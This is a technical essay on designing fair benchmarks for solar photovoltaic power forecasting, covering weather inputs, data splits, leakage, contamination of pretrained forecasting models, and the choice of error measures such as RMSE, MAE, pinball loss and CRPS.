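Two 2026 studies ran the same models with both forecast weather and after-the-fact weather data. *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting* trained 200 small neural networks on satellite weather observations at two small US systems and tested them on data from 2022. It then replaced the observations with HRRR forecasts issued late the previous evening. Dehghan and colleagues compared archived 24-hour-ahead forecasts with two after-the-fact sources, ECMWF's analysis (its best estimate of the weather at each moment) and the ERA5 reanalysis.

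| Test | After-the-fact weather | Rise in error with forecast weather |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage study, Nevada | Satellite observations | 11% (MAE) |
| Two-stage study, Colorado | Satellite observations | 68% (MAE) |
| Southampton, random test days | ECMWF analysis | 13.1% (RMSE) |
| Southampton, random test days | ERA5 | 7.8% (RMSE) |
| Southampton, test after training | ECMWF analysis | 4.2% (RMSE) |
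| Southampton, test after training | ERA5 | 12.5% (RMSE) |

The ERA5 rows follow from the errors that Dehghan and colleagues publish for each weather source. The gap between reanalysis and forecast scores depends on the site, the test design and which record of the past is treated as the truth, so no standard correction can turn one into the other.

With satellite weather, the two American systems had the same average error, 28 watts per kilowatt of capacity. With real weather forecasts, the error was 31 watts in Nevada and 47 in Colorado, where the HRRR's irradiance errors were much larger. A benchmark that used after-the-fact weather would therefore make the two systems look equally hard to forecast.

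The 68% probably overstates the unavoidable loss. The HRRR predicted too much sun at both systems and at all seven ground stations the researchers checked. Their networks had trained on observed weather, so they could not learn this bias. The researchers deliberately kept the two steps separate, and they note that training on forecasts might let the networks compensate. Benchmark participants should therefore receive archived forecasts for both the training and test periods.

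The weather forecasts used in training should also be about as old as those used in the test. In *A Retrospective Study of Multiscale Power Residuals and Clear-sky-index Persistence*, replacing only the weather values raised the four-hour error by 0.573 points in one test period, while changing only the inputs that encode the weather forecast's age raised it by 2.149 points. All of the more than one million training examples came from the same range of forecast ages, so the model had not learned how to use an age outside that range. The larger increase therefore points to a gap in the training data and is weak evidence about the value of newer weather forecasts.

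The rule must cover the reference forecasts too. Dehghan and colleagues measure skill against a version of smart persistence that rescales the previous day's output with the irradiance of the target day, which is known only afterward. When they switched to predicted weather, the error of this reference rose by 16% with random test days and by 9% with later test days, more than the error of their own model. The model's skill score therefore rose from 31% to 33% with random test days and from 2.5% to 7.1% with later ones, although its forecasts had become worse.

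### Separate tracks for separate information

Both kinds of test are valid, but their scores should not appear in one ranking. A shared benchmark could have four tracks that differ in the information a model may use.

| Track | Information about the target hours | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Site data only | The sun's position | How much a model gets from the plant's own history |
| Common weather | One archived NWP forecast that the organisers supply | The forecasting method, with equal inputs |
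| Open | Anything that had arrived by the issue time | The complete forecasting service |
| After-the-fact weather | Reanalysis or observations | The step from weather to power |

The common-weather track should provide the main ranking. If teams used their own weather forecasts, a mediocre model with expensive data could beat a better one with free data, and readers couldn't tell whether the model or the data made the difference. The site-data track is mainly useful for forecasts up to a few hours ahead. On SolarBench, the network that used only past measurements became much less accurate as the lead time grew.

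The open track lets commercial providers use their own weather data, which they might see as part of their product and a strength that a common file would remove. It is also the hardest track to police, because participants would have to show when each input arrived. Weather forecasts computed afterwards are especially suspect, because a machine-learning weather model run over 2022 today may have been trained on the weather of 2022. An open track is much safer with live forecasts that the organisers collect before the target hours begin. Möhrlen and colleagues warn that providers can otherwise replace a forecast with a fresher and more accurate one.

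The last track produces estimates and should be called an estimation track. It would still suit the kind of comparison R²Energy makes, and it becomes more informative if teams also enter the same method in the common-weather track. The difference between a team's two scores would then show how much of its error comes from the weather forecast and how much from its model of the plant. SolarBench already includes both ERA5 data and GFS forecasts for its sites, so its users could run both tests now, provided they state which weather data each model received.

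## How should the data be split, and how long should the test period be?

A benchmark has to control the data a model learns from before the test as strictly as the data it may see at the issue time. Suppose the 10 MW farm has hourly records for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which a researcher divides into training, validation and test sets. In training, software usually adjusts the model's parameters until the errors on the training set are small. The researcher uses the validation set to compare versions of the model, decide when to stop training, or fit the weights of a combined forecast. The published score comes from the test set, which Khan and colleagues recommend using only once. A researcher who changes the model after seeing the test score is using the test set as a second validation set.

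### Four splits and the questions they answer

| Split | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | How accurate is a model in the months after its training data end? | The test often covers only one season |
| Rolling-origin | How accurate is a model that its owner retrains regularly? | The first rounds have little training data |
| Random days | How well can a model fill in missing days of a record? | Training days surround almost every test day |
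| Held-out plants | How accurate is a model at a plant it has never seen? | Training plants nearby may share the test plant's weather |

In a rolling-origin test, the researcher could train on 2023 and 2024, forecast January 2025, add January to the training data, forecast February, and so on through December. The score then covers a whole year, and each forecast comes from a model trained only on earlier data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) points out that training once and only moving the forecasts forward takes less computing. This measures something slightly different, because a model that isn't retrained gets worse as the panels age and weather services upgrade their forecasts.

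A company that wants forecasts for a new plant needs to split the data by both plant and time, training the model on other plants up to the end of 2024 and testing it on the new plant in 2025. Meyer and colleagues call this kind of double split the current best practice for pretrained models, though few benchmarks use it.

Dehghan and colleagues tested the same models at one Southampton plant under two of these designs. For the random-day test, they divided 391 days into five groups and forecast each group with models trained on the others. For the rolling-origin test, they trained on the first 120 days and then forecast four successive windows of 67 to 70 days, retraining before each one. The daylight nRMSE of their combined model was 12.4% of capacity in the random-day test and 18.1% in the rolling-origin test. Its improvement over smart persistence fell from 31.2% to 2.9%. The uncertainty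 interval for the 2.9% improvement is −6.3% to 11.4%, so the model may have been no better than smart persistence.

The error of smart persistence hardly changed between the two tests (18.1% and 18.6%), which suggests that the test days were about equally hard. The learned models lost an advantage that the random split had given them, but not all of that advantage came from leaked information. The rolling-origin models also had to forecast seasons missing from their training data, which contained no day from the same calendar month for 53.8% of the scored daylight hours. One year of data can't separate the effect of leakage from that of unseen seasons. A second year would have removed most of the unseen months.

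The split also affected which model looked most useful. A neural network received about 44% of the weight in the combined forecast with a random-day split and 11% with a rolling-origin split.

Shuffled cross-validation, which ignores time order, is poorly suited to PV output because the plant, the weather inputs and the seasons all change during the record. Dehghan and colleagues cite work showing that it can be valid for models that predict a series from its own past, under certain assumptions about the errors.

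### How test data get into training

The simplest form of data leakage is caused by randomly assigning single hours to the training and test sets. If 12:00 and 14:00 on a cloudy day are in the training set and 13:00 is in the test set, a flexible model can estimate the 13:00 value by interpolation. Shuffling overlapping forecast windows is worse. If a new 24-hour window starts every hour, neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 target values, so the training set contains nearly all the target values for each test window.

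Splitting by whole days removes this overlap, but weather and plant conditions often last longer than a day. Snow can cover the panels for a week, and an inverter can be out of service for just as long. If a researcher puts a random 10% of days in the test set, 99% of those days will have a training day directly before or after them. With week-long test blocks, the nearest training day is 2.3 days away on average, and discarding a few days on each side of a block increases that distance.

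A chronological split has fewer borders between periods, but training windows can still cross them. If the test period starts on 1 January 2025, a 24-hour training forecast issued at noon on 31 December has half of its target values in the test period. *Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* deletes such windows, which removed only 16 of 12,636 at the border between its two final validation periods. A forecast issued on 1 January can safely use the output of 31 December, as it would in real use.

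If days are split at random, a test day can also appear in a training example as the previous day. Dehghan and colleagues used a neural network that takes the previous seven days as input, so they blanked out the output of validation and test days wherever it would have appeared in that history.

Data preparation can also leak information from the test period into training. Many models need inputs on a common scale, so researchers subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. If they calculate these figures from the whole record, the values depend partly on the test period. Sheng and colleagues calculate them from the training data only. A single mean probably does little damage, but the damage grows with the detail of what the researcher fits. A climatology averaged over all three years of the farm's record takes a third of its value for each hour from the test year.

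Tuning on the test set is harder to detect, because the published split looks correct. After scoring their main pipeline, Dehghan and colleagues found that dropping one group of solar inputs reduced its rolling-origin error from 18.1% to 15.0% of capacity. They kept 18.1% as their headline result because they had found the improvement using the test data. Trying many versions can also lower the best test error by chance, without any real improvement. If 20 equally good models have test errors that differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the best will look about 0.9 points better than it is.

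### Nearby plants on both sides of the split

A held-out plant is not an independent test if its neighbours are in the training set for the same dates. *RainCheck* (2026) shows this problem in rainfall prediction at weather stations in Bangladesh. One of its models, which used only the station and the date as inputs, explained 19% of the variation in rainfall amounts when the researchers shuffled the rows at random, 8% when they tested on later years, and none at stations outside the training set. Under the random split, other stations' rows for the same day were in the training data, so the model could partly learn which dates had been wet. On another measure, this model scored higher under the random split than any model did on later years, including models given the previous week's rain.

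Information from the test period can leak into training even without shuffling. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid in which the researchers kept all metro data out of training. The error for the metro was 43% lower when the training data for buses, roads and trains continued through the metro's test period than when all the series stopped at the same date. The output of PV plants under the same clouds is also correlated, so the same leak could occur.

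*Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026) treats a random 80:20 split as a best case and notes that most outage studies use one. Its two stricter designs, which leave out either a whole state or the entire region on a particular date, would also suit PV. A PV benchmark could hold out whole regions rather than scattered plants, and end the training data for every plant before the test period begins.

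### SolarBench: days from every season

Nie and colleagues assign whole days to training or testing, with roughly 5–10% of each site's days in the test set. They chose the test days from across the whole record to include different seasons, years and kinds of sky. To do this, they looked at each day's output or irradiance curve, using an index of short-term variability as a guide.

Scattering the test days across the record is reasonable when the record is short. The Nottingham record covers one year, so a chronological split that kept the last 10% for testing would cover about five weeks of a single season. Scattering the test days over the year gives 18 to 37 days from all seasons. At a site with six months of data, it gives 9 to 18 test days.

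The drawback is that nearly every test day has training days beside it, some of them later. SolarBench's forecasts reach at most two hours ahead and start from the last 15 minutes of images and measurements, so the clouds on neighbouring days are of little help, though they might help in a day-ahead test. But a model can still learn temporary conditions at the site from those days, such as a smudge on the camera dome or a week of haze. In real use it will meet conditions it has not trained on, so the scores are probably somewhat too good.

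Choosing days by eye can also make the average error differ from the error to expect over a year, because researchers who favour variety will include a larger share of unusual days than a normal year has. The ranking of models should be affected less, since all of them are tested on the same days. The organisers could correct the average by weighting each type of sky by how often it occurs in the full record.

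Sites with long records don't need this compromise. The Paris record covers eight years, so its last full year would be 12.5% of the data, barely more than SolarBench already sets aside. Scoring the models on the Paris data with both kinds of test would show how much the neighbouring days help.

### R²Energy: a fixed share of the record

Sheng and colleagues split each dataset strictly by time, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. If these shares refer to calendar time, the dates of the solar records imply the following test periods.

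| Province | Record | Test days | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anhui | 1 January 2023 – 18 November 2024 | 138 | 4 July – 18 November 2024 |
| Shanxi | 30 October 2023 – 31 December 2024 | 86 | 7 October – 31 December 2024 |
| Guangxi | 1 January 2023 – 1 January 2025 | 146 | 9 August 2024 – 1 January 2025 |

The split correctly puts the test days after the training days. But apart from New Year's Day 2025, every test day falls in the second half of the year. The Shanxi test set therefore contains no spring days, although solar radiation there is strongest in spring. It would also contain hardly any of the heatwaves that the benchmark labels.

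The provinces are hard to compare as well. The GRU, a recurrent network, had a higher day-ahead error in Shanxi than in Anhui, but the two test periods share only 43 days, from 7 October to 18 November, so the difference could reflect season as well as climate.

Validation data, like test data, need to cover all the seasons. Shanxi's validation set would run from 25 August to 6 October, so the researchers would be choosing each model's settings on six weeks of late summer and early autumn, then testing them in late autumn and winter. *Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* has a longer record but a similar weakness, because it picks its strongest single model on data from October to December 2023 and then tests on January to October 2024.

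PV papers commonly reserve a fixed share of the data for testing. *A Hybrid TFT-NBEATS Framework for Robust Multi-Horizon Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* (2026) keeps the last 15% of each dataset. A 15% test set covers twelve months only if the record is at least six years and eight months long, and a 20% test set needs five years. General benchmarks have the same problem. GIFT-Eval keeps the final 10% for testing, and its data for the simulated Alabama plants cover only 2006, so the test period is about the last five weeks of that year. A benchmark should therefore fix the length of the test period in months and let the training share vary.

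### At least one full year

The usual recommendation is to test for at least twelve months, and *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* supports it with its regressions on long and short tests. The sun's height, day length, typical clouds and chance of snow all change over a year, so a model can forecast well in one season and poorly in another.

With three years of data, the 10 MW farm's owner can train on 2023, validate on 2024, retrain on both years with the chosen settings and test on 2025. With two years, the owner can still run a rolling-origin test by training on the first year and forecasting the second month by month. Khan and colleagues advise doing all tuning on time-ordered folds inside the training period, which removes the need for a separate validation year.

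A plant with only one year of data doesn't have enough for a year of training and a year of testing. It can still be a held-out plant, where models trained on earlier data from other places are tested on its whole year. That would be more informative than testing on the last seven weeks of its own record.

Whether a one-year test is long enough depends on what the score is for. When two models forecast the same hours, much of the effect of an unusually cloudy summer cancels out. It does not cancel out for an owner who wants to know what error to expect, because a one-year test contains only one August. If the error in a single August typically differs from the long-term August average by 15%, the average of four independent Augusts will typically differ from it by about 7.5%.

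Rare weather is the strongest reason to test over several years. Each station in Guangxi has only about nine rainstorm hours a year, and many of those hours come from storms that also hit other stations, so a one-year score for rainstorms might depend on two or three events. *RainCheck* tests on 2005 to 2013, which is possible because rain gauges have much longer records than PV plants.

Longer test periods have a drawback, since they include years when the plant was newer and the weather models were worse. Publishing a separate score for each year mostly solves this problem and shows how much the results vary from year to year.

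### Models that may have trained on the test data

All these splits assume that the researcher decides what the model trains on, but the developers of a pretrained model such as Chronos-2 have already made that decision. *Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* kept its 2024 test data out of its own training, but its researchers could not establish whether Chronos-2 had been pretrained on data from the Californian plant, which is in the public PVDAQ database. Without further training, Chronos-2 had a daylight error of 7.7% of capacity, against 4.5% for LightGBM, a tree-based model trained on the plant's records. This gives no sign that Chronos-2 had memorised the plant's data, but it doesn't rule out a smaller advantage from having seen them.

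Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct leakage, where the training data includes the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it includes a related series from the same dates, such as the output of another plant under the same clouds. Of the 401 datasets they traced across 22 pretrained models published up to January 2026, only 6% had never been used to train any of the models.

The simulated "Solar-Energy" plants show how hard it can be to keep test data out of training data. Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2, trained on simulated plants from all US states at five-minute and hourly resolution. GIFT-Eval tests on the Alabama plants at ten-minute, hourly, daily and weekly resolution. TinyTimeMixer and Lag-Llama trained on another copy of the Alabama data from a different archive. The developers of TiRex and Toto noticed the overlap and left the dataset out of their training data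 as a precaution, but the TiRex team found it hard to verify whether the copies were identical. Some developers treat the same series at another resolution as a different series. Meyer and colleagues argue against this because hourly averages of a plant's output reflect the same clouds as the ten-minute values.

### How much does contamination help?

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's score improves when its training data overlaps with the test data or the test period. When Aksu and colleagues, who built the GIFT-Eval benchmark, retrained the model Moirai without the benchmark data that had been in its training set, it scored worse than the original on most of the affected datasets. Meyer and colleagues trained a small model to forecast the S&P 500 share index through the crash of early 2020. Including 2020 data for seven other share indices among the 484 training series reduced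 the error by about 12% during the crash and made no difference afterwards.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a smaller effect in a released model, Chronos. They compared about 260 American rain gauges whose records are in the Chronos training files with about 280 nearby gauges whose records are not. The gauges in the training data were slightly harder to forecast. After adjusting for this, they found that having seen a gauge lowered the error measure that Chronos trains on by at most 5–6%, if at all. The study could reliably detect only advantages of 11.5% or more.

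They also planted copies of rainfall records in new training data to find out how many times a model must see a record before it forecasts that record noticeably better. The number ranged from 8 to 80, except that Moirai showed no effect after 320. By their estimate, Chronos saw each day of the gauge records only about once in its original training. But TimesFM also forecast a record better after seeing near-copies and blends of it, starting at 20 to 40 exposures. Simulated plants in one state could supply many similar versions of the same cloudy day, although these would probably be less alike than the near-copies in this experiment. The low estimate for Chronos on rain gauge data therefore doesn't show that every model's solar forecasts are unaffected by earlier exposure.

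### Remedies

The safest remedy is to test on data newer than the model. Meyer and colleagues want every test observation to be later than the last training observation of any model in the comparison, which blocks both forms of leakage. They would let developers train on anything, because nobody can enforce a ban. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) tests forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic market zones, using only hours after the public release of the models it compares.

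Chronos-2 came out in October 2025, so a full year of newer PV data already exists, from November 2025 to October 2026. Timestral, another model in the Nordic study, was released on 15 October 2026, so a full year of newer data will not exist until October 2027, and by then there will be newer models. Of the PV tests described above, only part of the Southampton one meets the rule for Chronos-2, because the data in SolarBench and R²Energy end in 2024 or on the first day of 2025.

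Comparing a model's scores on old and new data can't measure contamination. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall from June 2024 onwards was easier for Chronos to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014 at gauges outside its training data, because the weather differed. Newer data does work as a remedy for contamination when every model is tested on the same new hours.

Even when the test data come from after a model's release, the model can still have an advantage on the kind of data it was trained on. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested 13 forecasters on data from January 2026 onwards, after all the models had been released. TimesFM still did best on visits to Wikipedia pages, the kind of data that made up most of its training collection. On those series, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on average, compared with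 0.09 places on other data.

In a PV benchmark, a model that has learned how solar output behaves from thousands of plants should get credit for that, just as a model trained on the benchmark's own training set does. But a good PV score misleads readers if they take it as proof that the model would do equally well on an unfamiliar kind of data, or assume that the model had no solar training.

A second remedy is to keep the test data hidden, which is easier for PV because many plant owners have never published their records. A live test, such as the one on *TS-Arena*, serves the same purpose.

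The third remedy is to require developers to declare their training data, with dates and original sources, since the same dataset often circulates under several names. These declarations are hard to check. *TSFMAudit* (2026) tries to detect contamination by briefly training a model further on a dataset and examining how it adapts, because a model should need to change less for data it was already trained on. The method outperformed simpler detectors on 187 datasets and six models, but the paper still describes the task as challenging. Yang and colleagues tested one of its signals, the size of the change in the model's parameters, and found that it did not separate the rain gauges in the Chronos files from the others.

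A PV benchmark should still ask for the declaration and, next to each score, list the model's release date and any solar data it trained on. If the developers can't say whether it trained on any, that entry should be "unknown", as it would be for Chronos-2 in the PVDAQ study.

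## Which error measures should decide the ranking?

To rank the models, the organisers have to reduce thousands of pairs of forecast and measured output for each model to one number. The formula they choose can change which model comes first, and there is no international standard for it yet. The International Energy Agency and the International Electrotechnical Commission were still working on standards for error evaluation in December 2025, according to *Standardized Error Evaluation and Decoupling Method for Wind Power Forecasting* (Yan and Li, 2025).

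### Four common measures

Let yᵢ be the measured output in hour i, eᵢ the forecast minus the measured output, and N the number of hours.

- MAE = (1/N) × Σ |eᵢ|
- RMSE = √((1/N) × Σ eᵢ²)
- Bias = (1/N) × Σ eᵢ
- MAPE = (100/N) × Σ |eᵢ / yᵢ|

Suppose the 10 MW farm's errors in four hours are +1, −1, +1 and −3 MW. The MAE is 1.5 MW, the RMSE is 1.7 MW and the bias is −0.5 MW. A model that missed by 1.5 MW in every hour would have the same MAE but an RMSE of only 1.5 MW. The RMSE is never below the MAE, and the gap between them widens when a few errors are much larger than the rest.

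Bias is a poor basis for a ranking because misses of +3 and −3 MW cancel to zero. It is still worth publishing because it reveals a fault that is easy to correct. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, so removing the constant bias of −0.5 MW would lower the RMSE in the example from 1.73 to 1.66 MW. Bias is also the part of the error that may not cancel when an operator adds up the forecasts for many plants, since a weather model such as the HRRR can predict too much sun at many sites at once.

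MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, exaggerates small misses near sunrise and sunset. If the farm produces 0.05 MW at dawn and the forecast was 0.25 MW, the miss is 2% of capacity but counts as a 400% error. A 2 MW miss at noon, when output is 8 MW, counts as 25%. At night the formula divides by zero. *Forecasting solar power output in Ibadan* (2025) rejects MAPE for this reason and uses the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the MAE by the average error of a simple forecast. MASE is common in general forecasting contests, but solar researchers rarely use it, according to *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (2022).

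MAPE is still one of the three most popular measures in the PV papers that *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* reviews. It probably came from business forecasting, where sales and demand seldom fall to zero. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) brings together four business surveys, and in three of them 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage errors.

### What to divide by, and what to do about the night

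To compare plants of different sizes, researchers divide the error by some measure of the plant's output. Suppose that the 10 MW farm has a mean output of 1.5 MW, an RMSE of 0.9 MW and an MAE of 0.5 MW over all hours, and that half of the hours are dark and error-free. The same forecasts then produce all of these figures:

| Measure | All hours | Daylight only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean output | 1.5 MW | 3.0 MW |
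| RMSE | 0.9 MW | 1.27 MW |
| RMSE as a share of capacity | 9% | 12.7% |
| RMSE as a share of mean output | 60% | 42% |
| MAE as a share of capacity | 5% | 10% |
| MAE as a share of mean output | 33% | 33% |

Leaving out the night halves the number of hours but does not change the sum of squared errors, so the mean squared error doubles and the RMSE rises by a factor of √2. The MAE and the mean output both double. Without the night, the RMSE therefore looks worse when divided by capacity and better when divided by mean output.

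Researchers use other divisors too. Nie and colleagues divide the RMSE by the root mean square of the measured values, a ratio that stays the same whether or not error-free nights are included. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Multi-Horizon Photovoltaic Forecast Error through Tree-Anchored Expert Combination*, divide by each system's highest output in the training period. They call the result a "scaled" error so that readers don't mistake it for a share of capacity. *Day-Ahead Hourly Forecasting of Power Generation from Photovoltaic Plants* (2019) divides each hour's error by the nominal power at that hour, which drops when part of the plant is down for maintenance. With half of the farm's inverters off, an error of 0.9 MW would count as 18% instead of 9%.

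AC capacity is the most practical divisor for errors in a benchmark. It is documented, so anyone can check it, and unlike mean output, it does not depend on the weather in the test period. However, plants in dull climates get small percentage errors partly because they produce little. If the organisers also publish each plant's mean daylight output, readers can convert the errors to percentages of that output.

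The main score should cover daylight hours only. Including the night rarely changes the order of models at a single plant, because it shrinks every model's error by the same factor. But it distorts comparisons between seasons by making winter tests look easier. In Britain about two thirds of the hours are dark in December and under a third in June, so an all-hours RMSE is about 58% of the daylight RMSE in December and 84% in June.

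The organisers should define daylight by the height of the sun, because defining it by measured output above zero would drop the days when snow covers the panels. They also need a rule for impossible values. Sun and colleagues limit their forecasts to zero or more but keep slightly negative meter readings, so even a perfect model would have a small error near zero.

### How the measure picks the winner

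Suppose the weather forecast for noon gives a 0.6 probability that the sky clears, in which case the farm delivers 8 MW, and a 0.4 probability that a cloud bank stays, in which case it delivers 2 MW. The table gives the average result of three forecasts over many such hours.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 MW, the more likely outcome | 2.4 MW | 3.8 MW | 120% | +2.4 MW |
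| 5.6 MW, the mean | 2.9 MW | 2.9 MW | 90% | 0 |
| 2 MW, the less likely outcome | 3.6 MW | 4.6 MW | 45% | −3.6 MW |

The three forecasters may have the same information about the weather, yet each wins on a different measure. The forecast that minimises the RMSE is the mean of the possible outcomes, here 5.6 MW, although the farm will not deliver that amount. The forecast that minimises the MAE is the median, which is 8 MW because that outcome has a probability of more than half. MAPE favours low forecasts because it weights errors most heavily when output is low.

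Gneiting shows that some error measures can rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one. In a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, a statistician who knew the underlying process always forecast the true mean, an optimist always forecast 5 and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. Of these three, the statistician had by far the lowest squared error. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97) and a much lower percentage error, and the optimist had the lowest error when it was measured as a share of the forecast instead of the outcome. A fourth forecaster, who knew each formula in advance and adapted to it, matched or beat the others every time.

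The same thing happens with real solar forecasts. Nie and colleagues trained all their neural networks to minimise squared error. At 60 minutes ahead, the model with the lowest RMSE differed from the model with the lowest MAE at five of their eight sites. Smart persistence had the lowest MAE at three sites, by narrow margins, but the lowest RMSE at none. In Golden, Colorado, at 10 minutes ahead, the ViT network's RMSE was 16% lower than smart persistence's, but its MAE was 5% higher.

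Sun and colleagues varied the training target. They combined eight models for two PV systems in Nevada and fitted the weights once to absolute errors and once to squared errors. The absolute-error version had an MAE 3.2% lower than that of their best single model, a tree-based one, and the squared-error version had an MAE 1.2% lower. An older combination, also fitted to squared errors, had the lowest RMSE. Its RMSE was 0.4% lower than the absolute-error version's, but its MAE was 2.7% higher. In theory, the new squared-error version should also have had a lower RMSE than the absolute-error version, but it did not. This may be because, after fitting the weights, the researchers used the MAE to decide how far to blend each combination with the tree model.

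A protocol has to specify the target quantity before anyone submits a forecast. Gneiting describes two ways to do this. The organisers can publish the scoring formula in advance, so that forecasters can optimise for it, or they can ask for a named quantity, such as the mean or the 20th percentile, and score it with a measure that is consistent for it. A measure is consistent for a quantity if a forecaster who submits that quantity gets the best expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Most PV papers do neither, and instead compute several measures for an unspecified "forecast".

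The mean is the better single number for a shared PV benchmark, because the means for separate farms sum to the mean of their total output. If a grid operator sums the forecasts for 100 farms that all face the noon described above, the mean forecasts total 560 MW, which is the expected combined output. The median forecasts total 800 MW, which is 240 MW too high on average, even though each one is the best possible forecast for its farm by MAE. A trader with a single farm may still prefer the median. Möhrlen and colleagues note that in energy trading the cost of an error is usually proportional to its size, which makes the MAE more informative than the mean squared error.

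### Pinball loss and CRPS

A forecaster who submits a whole distribution doesn't have to choose between 8, 5.6 and 2 MW. One way to score a distribution is to score its percentiles one at a time with the pinball loss. If q is the forecast for the percentile at level α (0.1 for the 10th percentile) and y is the measured output, the loss is

α × (y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − α) × (q − y) if y is below q

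The forecast in the first section was 3 MW at the 10th percentile and 8 MW at the 90th. If the farm delivers 5 MW, the losses at those percentiles are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 MW and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 MW. If it delivers only 1 MW, they are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 MW and 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 MW. Forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the percentiles they actually believe. Raising the 10th percentile forecast slightly increases the loss by 0.9 for each extra megawatt in hours when output ends up below it, and reduces the loss by 0.1 in the other hours. The two effects balance when output falls below the forecast in exactly 10% of hours.

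For an 80% interval, the interval score is ten times the sum of the two losses. This equals the width of the interval plus ten times the distance by which the output falls outside it. The interval from 3 to 8 MW scores 5 when the farm delivers 5 MW and 25 when it delivers 1 MW. An interval from 0 to 10 MW always contains the output, so it always scores 10.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution at once. If F(t) is the forecast probability that output will be t or less,

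CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the output turned out to be t or less and 0 otherwise. For the two-outcome noon, F is 0.4 everywhere between 2 and 8 MW. If the farm delivers 8 MW, the CRPS is 0.4² × 6 = 0.96 MW. If it delivers 2 MW, the CRPS is 0.6² × 6 = 2.16 MW. The average over many such hours is 1.44 MW. A forecaster who overstated the chance of clear sky as 90% would average 1.98 MW.

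The pinball loss and the CRPS are both proper scores, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by submitting what they really believe. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so the best such forecast, 8 MW, scores 2.4 MW. A benchmark can therefore list point forecasts and distributions in one table, in the same unit. The CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles, so organisers who collect only some percentiles can approximate it.

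The choice of percentiles matters. HEFTCom2024, the contest on British wind and solar power, asked for nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025, *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*). Its scores don't measure in detail how well a team forecast the rarest 10% of shortfalls, which are what a grid operator holds reserve for. A benchmark for reserve planning would need more extreme percentiles and a longer test to score them.

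### Calibration and sharpness

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters should make their distributions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Calibration means that forecasts agree statistically with outcomes, so output should fall below the forecast 10th percentile in about 10% of hours. Sharpness is how narrow the distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts.

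The 2023 study of seven US stations by Gneiting and colleagues shows why neither property is enough alone. The table gives the results of four methods for forecasting day-ahead irradiance at Bondville, Illinois. Their intervals should have contained 83.3% of the observations.

| Method | Mean interval width | CRPS | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records sorted by clear-sky irradiance, no weather forecast | 388 W/m² | 82.9 W/m² | Close |
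| Outcomes of past days with similar weather forecasts | 272 W/m² | 56.2 W/m² | Close |
| Neural network that outputs a truncated normal distribution | 215 W/m² | 52.5 W/m² | Intervals too narrow |
| Neural network with a flexible distribution | 246 W/m² | 50.8 W/m² | Close |

The first method was well calibrated, but its intervals were so wide that it was almost useless for planning. The third had the narrowest intervals at every station, but at six of the seven they contained too few observations because real irradiance doesn't follow the bell-shaped distribution the network uses. The last method had slightly wider intervals than the third and the lowest CRPS at all seven stations.

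Forecast intervals can contain 80% of observations, as 80% intervals should, and still be faulty. Both ends may be too low, with 2% of observations below the interval and 18% above, so Gneiting and colleagues recommend checking each end separately. The intervals may also be too wide under clear skies and too narrow under broken cloud. If they contain every observation on the clear half of the days and 60% on the cloudy half, average coverage is still 80%, but a battery owner gets unreliable intervals on the cloudy days, when they matter most. Organisers can detect this by publishing coverage separately for different kinds of sky.

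Calibration shouldn't count separately in the ranking, since the CRPS already penalises poor calibration, though not heavily. In HEFTCom2024, the team UI BUD came second with an average pinball loss of 23.2 MWh, against 22.2 for the winner, although its forecasts were substantially too high. UI BUD had the lowest loss of all the teams between 8:00 and 20:00 UTC and would have won if only those hours had counted, but it lost its lead during the night, when only the wind farm was producing.

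### Ramps

Average errors are a poor measure of whether a model can predict ramps. *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* recommends the RMSE for short-term forecasts because it is sensitive to spikes. The RMSE does give large errors more weight, but a model can still get a low RMSE by never forecasting a spike.

Möhrlen and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasts of the same ramp. One has the right size and steepness but comes at the wrong time, one is at the wrong level, and one is not steep enough. The first is the only one with the right shape, but it has the highest MAE, at 0.08 of capacity against 0.06 and 0.05 for the others.

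SolarBench has a separate ramp measure for this reason. Across sites and lead times, the image-based networks had a median RMSE about 10% to 20% lower than smart persistence, but they often caught fewer than 5% of the ramps. At the four sites where ViT had the lowest RMSE at 60 minutes ahead, it caught between 0% and 1.4% of the ramps.

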